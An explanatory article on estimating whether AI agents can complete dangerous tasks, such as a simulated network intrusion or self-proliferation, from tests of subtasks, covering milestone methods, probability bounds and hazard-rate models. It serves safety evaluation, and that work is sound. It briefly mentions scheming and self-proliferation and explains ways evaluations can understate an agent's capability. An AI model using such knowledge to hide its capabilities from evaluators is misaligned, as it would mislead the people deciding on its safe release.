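# Inferring what an AI system can do end to end from tests of separate subtasks

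## What does it mean to measure an ability in parts?

AI developers and government institutes run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether an AI system could carry out a seriously harmful task, such as breaking into a company's computer network. Some evaluators give the system the whole task, while others test it on parts of the task and infer whether it could manage the whole. Developers use these inferences when deciding whether a model is safe to release, and policymakers use them when deciding who should have access to it. The inference can be wrong because a system may pass every part but fail the whole task, or fail a part but still reach the goal in a way the evaluator did not foresee.

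### One intrusion, split two ways

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. It is a cyber range, a closed network where evaluators can safely test attack ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the attack as 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of the network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack involves exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords and other credentials, moving from one machine to the next, and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

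An evaluator can divide this intrusion into steps, in the order an attacker would face them. Each step produces something a later step needs, such as a map of the network, a password or a foothold on a server. Security professionals have long described attacks this way. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a seven-stage chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious code), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and finally carrying out the attacker's goal.

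The evaluator can also ask which general abilities the intrusion requires throughout. The attacker has to plan, keep track of what it has learned over a very long series of actions, and notice when an approach has failed. These are component abilities. They aren't tied to any single step, and an evaluator can test each one without a network, for instance with a planning puzzle or a memory exercise.

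Some tests fall between the two. In a capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, the solver exploits a weakness in a small self-contained system to find a hidden string of text, the flag. McFadyen and colleagues also use a suite of 71 such exercises, in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering. Reverse engineering is thus both a link in the chain of The Last Ones and a skill that evaluators test in isolation. A single test can also split an ability both ways. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents investigate a network after a break-in, has 280 checkpoints, each tied to evidence that the agent must find in one scenario. Each checkpoint also belongs to at least one item in a list of capabilities, so the same results give scores by scenario or by capability. Unlike a score from a standalone exercise, a capability score of this kind comes from situations in which the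 agent had to use the capability as part of an investigation.

The two ways of splitting a task raise different problems. Tests of separate steps can miss how the steps connect. Suppose that the attacker finds a password at step 9 and needs it at step 14. It must have kept the password and must recognise that this is the place to use it, but a test that begins at step 14 with the password supplied checks neither. Tests of component abilities can miss whether a model uses an ability at the right time and alongside others. A model may write a good plan whenever a test calls for one yet never stop to plan in the sixth hour of an intrusion, or it may plan well until it also has to keep track of a dozen half-explored machines. Component scores are also harder to combine. Steps come in an order, so an evaluator can measure how often the agent passes one after passing those before it, but no comparable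 rule turns a planning score and a memory score into a chance of stealing the database. Tests of component abilities are still attractive for some feared behaviours, such as scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend), because it is much harder to write down a fixed list of steps for them.

### The terms, applied to the intrusion

*Full-task success*, or end-to-end success, means the AI system begins at the exercise's normal starting point and gets the data out of the database without help. A *subtask* is any part of the intrusion that an evaluator can test and score separately, such as cracking one password or working out what one program does. Benchmark authors often call the scored points checkpoints.

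A *milestone* is a subtask that the evaluator treats as a required step, with a fixed place in the order. "Log in to the second server" is a milestone if the evaluator assumes that nobody can reach the database without going through that server. The assumption is wrong if there is an alternative route, such as an administrator's password in a forgotten file elsewhere that opens the database directly. Benchmarks handle this possibility in different ways. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) uses security challenges that each have a single solution path, and derives an ordered list of checkpoints from each published solution. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which covers long tasks in ordinary computer use, has an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. It applies them all to the final state of the computer, in no fixed order, to allow different valid solutions.

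A *prepared state* is a starting point that the evaluator sets up as if the agent had already passed the earlier milestones. In the intrusion, the evaluator might log the agent in to the second server, hand it the stolen password with some notes on the network, and test only what comes next. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes creating such a state from either a human-written solution to the earlier steps or one of the agent's own successful runs through them. The choice may matter, since a human expert's notes are probably tidier than an agent's own. The milestone method, which estimates full-task success by multiplying the success rates at successive milestones, relies on prepared states.

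Evaluators don't need prepared states if they take the subtask results from full runs. *RangeFactory* (2026) places a private objective on each of three machines that the attacker must take in order, and counts success at one, two and three machines within the same run. Evaluators then don't have to assume that the agent would have reached a later machine in the condition the test presumed. However, only runs that get past the second machine give information about the third.

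*Partial credit* is a score for the share of subtasks that the agent passes, whether or not it reaches the goal. An agent that completes 8 of the 32 steps scores a quarter. Such scores are easy to confuse with success rates, and Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, a benchmark of 40 CTF tasks, keep three numbers apart for that reason:

- Unguided performance is 1 if the agent finds the flag on its own and 0 if it does not.
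- Subtask-guided performance is also 1 or 0 for the flag, but the agent first works through a series of questions that lead up to it.
- Subtask performance is the share of those questions, the flag included, that the agent gets right.

One of their tasks has five questions: which file holds the login details, which file holds the flaw, which operator in the code is faulty, what type of value gets past the check, and what the flag is. An agent that misses only the second question scores four fifths in partial credit and 1 in guided performance. Neither score measures full-task success in the sense above, because the agent learned from the questions that there was a faulty operator to look for.

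The *scaffold* is the software, tools and memory around a model that let it act over many steps. In the intrusion, it passes the model's commands to a terminal, returns the output, and condenses the record of earlier actions when that record grows too long for the model to read at once. A model inside a scaffold is usually called an agent, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold together. Results also depend on the budget, which McFadyen and colleagues cap at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each run of The Last Ones. Every result on the range therefore applies to a specific combination of model, scaffold and budget.

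### Why evaluators split tasks

The most pressing reason to measure an ability in parts is that end-to-end tests can take a lot of compute. If an agent succeeds with probability P in each independent run, the first success takes 1/P runs on average, as Højmark and colleagues note. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, that average is 1,000 runs, but there is about a 37 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that 1,000 runs produce no success. An evaluator who wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success needs about 3,000 runs. If each run used the full 100 million tokens, the first 1,000 would use 100 billion. A success rate of 1 in 1,000 still matters when the harm is grave and an attacker can keep trying.

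Now suppose the task has three stages, and an agent that reaches a stage passes it one time in ten. Each stage then takes ten runs on average to show a success, and those runs are shorter than runs of the whole task. Multiplying the three rates gives the same 1 in 1,000. This method is appealing because it needs fewer and shorter runs, but whether the multiplication is valid depends on where the three rates come from and whether the agent really has to pass every stage.

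Splitting a task into parts also gives earlier warning. Under pass/fail scoring, successive models all score zero until one succeeds. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that simulates 90 per cent of a procedure correctly, fails at the last step, and gets the same 0 as a system that can do none of it. The paper recommends intermediate checkpoints, partly so that decision-makers can see how close a model is to a danger threshold before it crosses it.

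Results by stage can show where an agent is weak and where its strength would matter most to an attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues use records of real incidents and expert estimates to identify bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that have traditionally required the most time, effort and knowledge. An AI system that speeds up a stage that was already easy changes little. If it makes a bottleneck easy, many more people may be able to carry out attacks that only well-resourced groups could manage before, so defenders have reason to strengthen that stage first. They could not identify that stage from a single success rate for the whole attack.

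Evaluators may also test a task in parts because running it whole would be dangerous or take too long. No responsible laboratory would let an AI system direct the production of a dangerous pathogen to learn whether it could. The laboratory can instead test the system on the same techniques with a harmless organism, or give it a failed experiment to diagnose. Laboratory protocols may also take weeks, which may be too long to wait for a single observation before a release decision.

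Success on a single subtask sometimes matters in its own right. If the worry is a human attacker who is stuck at one stage and turns to an AI system for help, full-task success is the wrong measure, because the human will do the rest. Gekker and colleagues therefore use subtask results to assess AI help to human attackers, and unguided success on the complete task to assess systems that act on their own.

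### Three claims from the same data

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on each of the intrusion's 32 steps, starting each from a prepared state, and records which ones it passes. Someone may want to conclude from this record that the agent can carry out the whole intrusion, that it cannot, or that it is closer to doing so than last year's agents were. Evidence that justifies one of these conclusions may do little to support the others.

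To show that an agent can do a whole task, an evaluator needs to find only one route that works. A single success on the full task is enough, although it doesn't show how often the agent would succeed. To show this from tests of separate subtasks, the evaluator has to establish that the tested steps form a complete route, that the agent passes every one, and that it would still pass them when starting from the results of its own earlier steps. If the evidence is about component abilities, the evaluator needs reason to think the agent would use them without being prompted.

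Subtask tests matter a great deal for the claim that an agent cannot do the whole task. One step is enough to support this claim if every route to the database passes through it and the agent reliably fails it. Both conditions are hard to establish. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a failure may mean only that the model ran out of budget, and a real attacker might have more tokens or a better scaffold. The test may also be faulty. In Anthropic's experience, when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many trials, the most common cause is a broken task. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that failures from prepared states are evidence about single attempts, while the risk in deployment comes from a campaign of many. To infer the risk of a campaign from these failures, an evaluator has to assume that success rates in real use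 are no higher than those from prepared states, whatever has happened before. They call this the transport assumption, and tests from prepared states do not check it.

"It is getting closer" compares an older agent with a newer one, so both must face the same tests, with the same scoring and matched budgets. The score must also rise and fall with real progress, which a count of steps does only roughly. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a run that completes 22 of the 32 steps (69 per cent) corresponds to about 6 of the 14 hours (43 per cent) that a human expert would need for the whole attack. (AISI later estimated 20 hours for the whole attack.) If the scoring rule counts every checkpoint the agent ever reached, an agent that completes a step and then undoes it also keeps the credit. *PartHackBench* (2026) provides controlled tests for this flaw.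 A claim of progress still requires less than the other two claims, because the listed steps need not be sufficient for success or all be compulsory. For the same reason, it is weak evidence of how far the agent still has to go. An agent could improve at 31 of the 32 steps and be no more able to reach the database than before, if the last step is compulsory and the agent can't do it.

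## What do subtask success rates imply about the whole task?

The number of whole tasks an agent completes depends on how its subtask failures are distributed, as well as how many there are. For example, an agent might attempt 100 tasks, each requiring it to pass five subtasks, and pass 450 of the 500 subtasks, or 90 per cent. If the 50 failures fall in 50 different tasks, the agent completes 50 tasks. If they all fall in the same ten tasks, it completes 90. If each subtask has an independent 10 per cent chance of failure, the agent completes about 59 on average, because 0.9 to the fifth power is about 0.59.

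Failures bunch together in the same tasks when a common cause makes several subtasks succeed or fail together. An agent that misreads its instructions, or can't operate a tool it needs throughout, may fail every subtask in that task. Failures spread out across tasks when many tasks each contain a single hard subtask, at a different place in each. The average subtask success rate can be the same in both cases, so it can't show which pattern occurred. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on AI agents, concludes that competence at the parts does not reliably add up to full-task success.

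### The range that the rates allow

The limits in this example, 50 and 90 per cent, are a case of a general rule. Let p₁ to pₖ be the success rates on the k required subtasks. The agent can't complete the task more often than it passes the subtask it fails most, so the smallest p is an upper limit. For the lower limit, add up the failure rates. A run with several failures counts more than once in that sum, so the share of runs with at least one failure can't be larger than the sum. Subtracting the sum from 1 gives the lower limit, and the two together are:

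max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ P(full-task success) ≤ the smallest p

These are called the Fréchet bounds. If four subtasks have success rates of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, full-task success lies between 35 per cent (the sum of the rates minus 3) and 70 per cent (the lowest rate). Multiplying the rates gives 48 per cent. The rates alone don't justify a range narrower than the bounds, because either extreme is possible depending on how failures on different subtasks overlap.

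Separate rates are still more informative than their average. If an agent always passes four of the five subtasks and passes the last one half the time, its average is again 90 per cent, but both bounds are 50 per cent.

If a long task has ten required subtasks, each with a 90 per cent success rate, the success rate for the whole task could be anywhere from zero to 90 per cent. Low subtask rates also leave much uncertain. In the three-stage intrusion discussed earlier, where the agent passes each stage one time in ten, the rate for the whole task could be anywhere from zero to 10 per cent. The product of the three rates, 1 in 1,000, is a hundredth of that upper limit. The agent would reach the upper limit if one run in ten began with an insight into the network that let it pass all three stages, and it failed every stage in the other nine. An evaluator who multiplies the unconditional rates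 and reports 1 in 1,000 has assumed that this doesn't happen.

The lower limit is above zero only when the subtask failure rates add up to less than 1, so when subtask success rates are low, the bounds don't show that the agent ever completes the task. The bounds also apply only if all the rates describe the same population of full runs. If the evaluator measured each subtask in a separate test with tidier starting conditions, the true success rate for the whole task may fall outside the bounds.

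### Multiplying the right rates

There is a way of multiplying subtask rates that is exact whatever the dependence between subtasks. It is the chain rule of probability:

P(all k passed) = P(1st) × P(2nd, given the 1st) × … × P(kth, given all the earlier ones)

Each factor after the first is a conditional success rate, which is how often the agent passes a subtask after passing all the earlier ones. In the spread-out version of the example, suppose ten tasks fail at the first subtask, another ten at the second, and so on. Then 90 of the 100 tasks pass the first subtask, 80 of those 90 pass the second, and so on. The five factors are 90/100, 80/90, 70/80, 60/70 and 50/60, and their product is 50 per cent. In the bunched version, 90 of the 100 tasks pass the first subtask and all 90 pass the rest, so the product is 90 per cent. The unconditional rate is 90 per cent at every subtask in both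 versions, so multiplying the unconditional rates gives 59 per cent for each, which is wrong in both cases.

In full runs of an intrusion, the agent attempts a later step only after passing the earlier ones, so the success rates for each step are already conditional. If an evaluator starts the agent from a prepared state, the success rate could be higher or lower than the conditional rate. Runs that pass a hard early step may be the ones in which the agent understood the network, which would make the conditional rate higher. They may also reach the later step with most of the budget gone and a cluttered record of earlier actions, which would make it lower. The chain rule is an identity, but applying it to the wrong rates can still give a wrong estimate for the whole task.

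### How reliability engineers handle dependence

Nuclear engineers met the same problem when they estimated how often plant operators would make a series of errors. Suppose one operator leaves a valve open one time in a hundred, and a colleague who checks the valve misses the mistake one time in a hundred. If the errors are independent, both occur together once in 10,000 cases. But the colleague may be reading the same misleading label or trusting the first operator. For such cases, Guttmann and Swain's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1983) sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The analyst picks one of five levels of dependence, judging by how closely the two actions are related in function, place and time. Each level has a formula for the chance of the second error given the first. In the table, q is the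 chance of the second error if the two are independent.

| Dependence | Chance of the second error, given the first | Result for q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | q | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19q) / 20 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6q) / 7 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + q) / 2 | 0.505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

With high dependence, the operator and the checker both fail in 0.01 × 0.505 of cases, or about once in 200. That is 50 times the rate under independence. Even with low dependence, the rate is six times what it would be under independence.

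Dependence between two people's safety checks makes the plant less safe, because the plant is safe if either person gets it right. But dependence between subtasks raises the chance of success for an agent that has to pass all of them. If an agent must pass two subtasks and fails each in 10 per cent of runs, the high-dependence formula puts its chance of failing the second after failing the first at 55 per cent, so it fails both in 5.5 per cent of runs. It passes both in 100 − 10 − 10 + 5.5 = 85.5 per cent of runs, which is halfway between the 81 per cent expected under independence and the Fréchet upper limit of 90 per cent.

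Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, point out that THERP's five levels do not consistently span the possible values of dependence. Suppose the first subtask fails in 20 per cent of runs and the second in 10 per cent. Complete dependence would require the second to fail every time the first does, which is impossible because it fails only half as often. The levels also start at independence, so none of them can represent failures that coincide less often than they would by chance, as in the example where 50 failures spoil 50 tasks.

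Each formula is a weighted average of the failure probability if the actions were independent and certain failure, with certain failure weighted at 5, 14.3 or 50 per cent for the three middle levels. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that these weights never had a documented basis and that the handbook recommended revising them once data became available. Engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimated the weights from student operators who started up a simulated reactor, and found values between 20 and 100 per cent for eight pairs of actions. These estimates are fragile because each rests on one or two students who failed both actions, and because the calculation borrows a basic error rate of 1 in 1,000 from another method, although the students failed individual actions far more often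 than that. For example, if students failed the second action 25 per cent of the time after failing the first, the borrowed rate would imply a weight of about 25 per cent, but a true basic rate of 20 per cent would imply a weight of about 6 per cent.

THERP's approach would therefore give an AI evaluator a disciplined way to state an assumption about dependence between subtasks, but the evaluator would still need data from full runs to know whether the assumption was right. Reporting the estimate at several levels of dependence would at least show how much it changes with the level assumed.

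### Other routes and second tries

So far the agent has had to complete every subtask and has had one try at each. Alternative routes or extra tries raise its chance of success. If two independent routes lead to the database and the agent succeeds on each 30 per cent of the time, it fails on both in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of cases, so it reaches the database in 51 per cent. If a step has a 30 per cent success rate and the agent can make three independent tries, it passes in 1 − 0.7³ = 66 per cent of cases.

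An evaluator who lists one route through a task and correctly multiplies the success rates of its steps has estimated the chance of success by that route. The system's overall chance of success, counting all routes, is at least as high. A safety assessment that relies on the estimate may therefore understate what the system can do and make it look safer than it is.

An agent's chance of completing the whole task depends heavily on whether it can retry a single step without losing its progress. If a task has three required steps and the agent has a 30 per cent chance of passing each, it has a 2.7 per cent chance of completing the task with one try per step. Three tries at the whole task raise this to about 8 per cent, while three tries at each step raise it to 28 per cent. In an intrusion, an agent can often run a failed exploit again from the same foothold, but a wrong password may lock the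 account or alert a defender. Evaluators need to know which failures end an attempt and which only delay it.

This arithmetic also requires retries and routes to be independent. If both routes require the same skill and the agent either has it or doesn't, a second route adds nothing to the first 30 per cent. If the agent's 30 per cent success rate on a step means that it always passes in three networks out of ten and never in the other seven, the second and third tries don't help. A review of agent metrics by METR, an organisation that measures AI agents' abilities, quotes figures for AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for coding problems. Its accuracy rose from close to zero on the first try to over 15 per cent with 1,000 tries and over 30 per cent with a million. If every problem had the same chance of success on each try, reaching 15 per cent after 1,000 tries would imply a chance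 of about 1 in 6,000, and a million tries would then solve almost every problem. The much lower actual figure suggests that a large share of the problems had far lower chances than the rest. The risk added by a long campaign of attempts depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent.

### Why completion can rise abruptly

Small changes in reliability have large effects when a task has many required steps. The table covers a 32-step intrusion, the length of The Last Ones, under the simplifying assumptions that all steps are equally hard and independent and that the first failure ends the run.

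| Reliability per step | Average number of steps completed | Share of runs that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 0.97 | 20.1 | 37.7% |
| 0.99 | 27.2 | 72.5% |

Improving the success rate per step from 90 to 91 per cent raises full-task success by about 1.5 percentage points, while improving it from 98 to 99 per cent adds about 20 points. A developer who tracked only the step rate would see a good score get slightly better while the model went from almost never stealing the database to usually stealing it. The average number of steps completed, a form of partial credit, would give the developer earlier warning.

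The abruptness depends on the assumptions behind the table. Suppose an agent completes each step 99 per cent of the time in half of its runs and 81 per cent of the time in the other half. Its average step success rate would be 90 per cent if every run could attempt every step, but it would complete about 36 per cent of runs, ten times the figure in the first row. The result also changes if some steps are harder than others. With 31 steps at 99.9 per cent and one at 10 per cent, full-task success is a little under 10 per cent, and it could jump when a new model learned to do the hard step.

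High reliabilities are also hard to measure precisely. A step with a true reliability of 97 per cent will fail at most once in 100 trials about one time in five, and an evaluator could easily take that result to mean 99 per cent. Pooling the trials from all 32 steps would distinguish an average of 97 per cent from one of 99 per cent, but an average hides the important differences between steps.

### A constant risk of failure per minute

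Most long tasks don't come with an agreed list of steps. METR instead describes a task by how long a skilled human takes over it, and finds the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its 50 per cent time horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a very simple model explains how success falls with length in METR's data. The agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, provided it hasn't failed already. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. A constant hazard makes success decay exponentially, like a radioactive substance:

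P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

Here T₅₀, the 50 per cent horizon, is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a one-hour horizon completes 25 per cent of two-hour tasks and about 6 per cent of four-hour tasks. Ord noted that the hazard is constant if a task is a long series of equal, independent subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole. He took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks do have this structure and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

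The constant-hazard model also predicts that an agent's 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, is about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, METR's figures were 15 and 59 minutes, so the first was about a quarter of the second. Across models, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizons, which is a larger gap than a constant hazard allows.

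Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter. A shape of 1 means the hazard is constant, a lower value means it falls as the task goes on, and a higher value means it rises. The fitted shape was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for humans. A shape between roughly 0.63 and 0.82 reproduces METR's four-to-sixfold gap. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. With a shape of 0.6, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete about 35 per cent of two-hour tasks, compared with 25 per cent under a constant hazard. It would do worse than a constant hazard implies on tasks much shorter than an hour.

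Hamilton's Weibull curve fitted the data about as well as METR's curve, but the two diverge sharply at high reliability. Ord notes that the 99 per cent horizon on the Weibull curve is a twentieth as long as on METR's. The data don't show which curve is more accurate.

The hazard can fall across a set of tasks even if agents do not become more reliable as they work through any one of them. Ord raised this possibility in his original paper. Some tasks are harder per minute than others, and most attempts at those tasks fail early, so the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the kind of curve METR fits, if it slopes gently enough, can arise entirely from tasks that each have a constant hazard, with the rate differing between tasks. Zhao also simulated data with a constant hazard within every task, and the Weibull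 fit gave a shape parameter of 0.53, which would normally suggest a steeply falling hazard.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If each task has its own constant hazard, and the mix of hazards is the same at every length, two runs of a 30-minute task both succeed as often as one run of a 60-minute task. If hazards fall within tasks, the single task that matches this success rate is longer than 60 minutes, and if they rise, it is shorter. For the strongest models, Zhao's median estimates correspond to a matching task length of about 43 minutes in the newer release of METR's data and 39 minutes in the older one. None of the main analyses found a statistically clear fall in the hazard for any model.

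The evidence for a rising hazard is less secure. In the older release, the hazard rose for all five of the strongest models, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches to guard against shared technical faults. In the newer release, it rose for nine of the ten strongest models on the full set of tasks, but for none of them on the tasks that humans had timed. Zhao's method also assumes that the first 30 minutes of a long task are like a whole 30-minute task. If difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs, the same pattern would appear even if the agent's reliability did not change during a task.

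The shape of METR's curve is therefore poor evidence about whether long tasks are chains of required subtasks, and thus about whether an evaluator can multiply subtask success rates to estimate success on the whole task. Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on longer and longer opening portions of the same task, with errors planted to test recovery. A cyber range with scored steps already provides some of this information, because a failed run shows how far the agent got, whereas METR's pass-or-fail results show only that it failed.

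## How does the milestone method estimate full-task success, and how accurate is it?

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the chain rule into a test procedure, which they published in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They wanted to estimate how likely an agent was to complete dangerous tasks at which it nearly always failed. Some of the tasks tested self-proliferation, which covers abilities such as acquiring resources and setting up infrastructure of its own. From the descriptions by Højmark and colleagues and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, the procedure has five steps:

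1. Divide the task into milestones and fix their order.
2. Build a prepared state for the start of each milestone. Phuong and colleagues used a human-written solution to the earlier steps, known as a golden solution.
3. Run the agent several times from each prepared state and count how often it passes the next milestone.
4. Turn each count into a range of plausible success rates. The calculation starts from a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely before any runs. After s successes in n runs, the average plausible rate is (s + 1) / (n + 2).
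5. Multiply across the milestones, and report the upper end of a one-sided 97.5 per cent credible interval. Given the prior and the runs, there is a 97.5 per cent probability that the full-task success rate lies below that figure.

The milestone method is attractive because it can give a more precise estimate than full runs. Take the three-stage task from earlier, in which the agent passes each stage one time in ten and completes the whole task one time in 1,000. An evaluator who makes 100 full runs has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no success and estimating zero. Even one success would give an estimate of 1 per cent, which is ten times too high. An evaluator who makes 100 runs at each stage will see about ten successes at each, and the product of the three success rates will usually be within about a factor of two of the right answer. The total running time is similar if each stage takes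 a third as long as a full run.

Højmark and colleagues proved that this advantage is general. With the same number of runs at each milestone as there would be full runs, the variance of the milestone estimate is no larger than that of the direct estimate, because

(1/p₁ − 1) + … + (1/pₖ − 1) ≤ 1/P − 1

where p₁ to pₖ are the conditional success rates and P is their product. In the example the left side is 27 and the right side is 999, so the variance falls by a factor of 37. (Their formula for the variance leaves out some small terms. With those included the factor is 34, and the inequality still holds.) The proof assumes that P really is the product of the milestone rates, which is true only if the agent has to pass every milestone.

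### Ten failures at each of four milestones

One of the self-proliferation tasks, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at each milestone. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the models, states that agents built on Pro and Ultra were not close to succeeding on most of the self-proliferation tasks. The milestone method quantifies how far they were from succeeding.

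Multiplying the raw success rates gives zero, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from ten runs per milestone. With the uniform prior, ten failures leave an average plausible rate of 1 in 12, and four such rates multiply to about 1 in 20,700. The upper end of the interval, which Phuong and colleagues reported as below 1 in 2,700, is higher because the true rates might be above these averages. That upper bound is for one complete trial, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues have since reanalysed the same record for an agent that can keep trying.

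The bound depends on how finely the evaluator divides the task. If "Implement paper" had been a two-milestone task with ten failures at each, the upper bound would have been about 1 in 27, or about 1 in 90 if all forty runs had gone into those two milestones. Part of the difference is justified, since an agent that fails at four compulsory steps has more obstacles to overcome than one that fails at two. But part of it comes from the priors. With ten milestones and no runs, the upper bound is 0.8 per cent, because the calculation multiplies ten rates that each have an uninformative prior.

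### Help from an expert

Repeated failures at a milestone don't show whether the agent was close to passing. Phuong and colleagues therefore proposed a companion method, expert best-of-N, which measures how much help the agent needs. At each step, the evaluator samples N candidate actions from the model and sorts them by the probability the model assigns them, highest first. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to make progress. The agent carries out that action, and the process repeats until the task is done.

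The method records more help the further down the list the expert has to go. A pick at rank i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information, which is equivalent to multiplying the estimated chance of success by a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). The weight is 1/2 for the first action on the list, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Over an endless list the weights add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over the ranks. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the weights for all the picks in the run.

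Højmark and colleagues compared this with importance sampling, which samples from a distribution that makes a rare event common, then weights each outcome by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. This weight should be close to 1 at a step where almost any action would make progress, because the expert's choice barely changes the odds. But expert best-of-N never gives a step a probability above 1/2, so it would estimate a 1 in 1,024 chance of success for an agent that needed no help through ten easy steps.

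A simple model shows that the method underestimates success most at steps where most actions are good. Suppose that good actions are scattered at random through a long list and that it doesn't matter which of them the expert takes. The correct weight for a step is then the share of actions that are good. If that share is 1 per cent, the method's average weight is 0.96 per cent. If the share is 10 per cent, the average weight is 8.3 per cent, and if it is 90 per cent, the average weight is only 47 per cent. The method is therefore reasonable for the hard decisions it was meant to measure, but long tasks also contain many routine ones, and each of these roughly halves the estimate.

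Rescaling the results afterwards would not fix this. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to the end of an easy task. Each step halves the estimate but barely changes the real success rate. After enough of them, the easy task has the same score as a hard one, so no conversion from scores to success rates could be right for both.

### The test against full runs

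Højmark and colleagues tested the accuracy of the two methods on ten tasks that agents could complete often enough for full runs to measure the success rate directly. They adapted four of the tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. All ten involved running code, using a terminal or solving logic and maths problems. They chose tasks in which each part depended on the one before, which should favour the milestone method. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o for six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo for four, with a limit of 30 messages per run. They made 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs at each milestone.

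The procedure differed from that of Phuong and colleagues in one respect. Each run at a later milestone continued from a randomly chosen successful run by the same agent at the previous milestone, and could use only the messages remaining in that run's allowance. The procedure used no human-written solutions.

The researchers then graded the full runs under two rules. Under the stricter rule, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone, in order, and the right final answer. Under the other, only the final answer counted. The table gives all results as percentages.

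| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate (upper end of interval) | Full runs: all milestones in order | Full runs: final answer only | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and run a program | 2 | 0.1 (0.3) | 1 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Debug a script | 2 | 36.4 (45.2) | 30 | 40 | 5.0 |
| Time to run to the Moon | 2 | 17.6 (23.2) | 20 | 25 | 0.0 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6 (75.3) | 72 | 76 | 13.8 |
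| Secret Santa puzzle | 3 | 31.7 (39.8) | 38 | 48 | 1.7 |
| Scavenger hunt in folders | 5 | 39.2 (47.7) | 46 | 79 | 0.4 |
| Food sales spreadsheet | 2 | 76.9 (84.4) | 73 | 95 | 5.5 |
| Fibonacci number | 3 | 24.8 (32.8) | 27 | 29 | 1.7 |
| Volume of freon | 2 | 55.6 (64.9) | 58 | 91 | 0.2 |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 95.2 (96.6) | 96 | 96 | 0.4 |

When runs had to pass every milestone in order, the method did well, with estimates averaging 44 per cent against 46 per cent for the full runs. Only one task, program editing, fell outside its 97.5 per cent interval, and that was because of a single success in 100 runs. A true rate of 0.3 per cent, which is inside the interval, would give about a one in four chance of at least one success in that many runs. The chain rule predicts this good fit when the later runs start from the agent's own states. The test did not use golden solutions, so it provides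 little evidence about them.

When only the final answer counted, the full-run success rate fell outside the estimated interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the estimate was too low each time. The full runs now succeeded 58 per cent of the time on average. On the Moon and Collatz tasks, the full-run rate was less than two percentage points above the interval, which is well within the sampling error of 100 runs. Other misses were far too large to be sampling error. The agent found the volume of freon in 91 per cent of runs, against an estimate of 56 per cent, and finished the scavenger hunt twice as often as estimated.

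Expert best-of-N was worse on almost every task. Højmark and colleagues made three runs per task, with 16 candidate actions at each step, and left failed runs out of the average, which can only have raised the estimates. Even so, no estimate was above 14 per cent, and the estimates had little relation to the real success rates. The flaw is clearest in the doubling task, in which the agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result, and so on. The agent succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but the estimate was 0.4 per cent, which is what eight picks from the top of the list would give (1/256).

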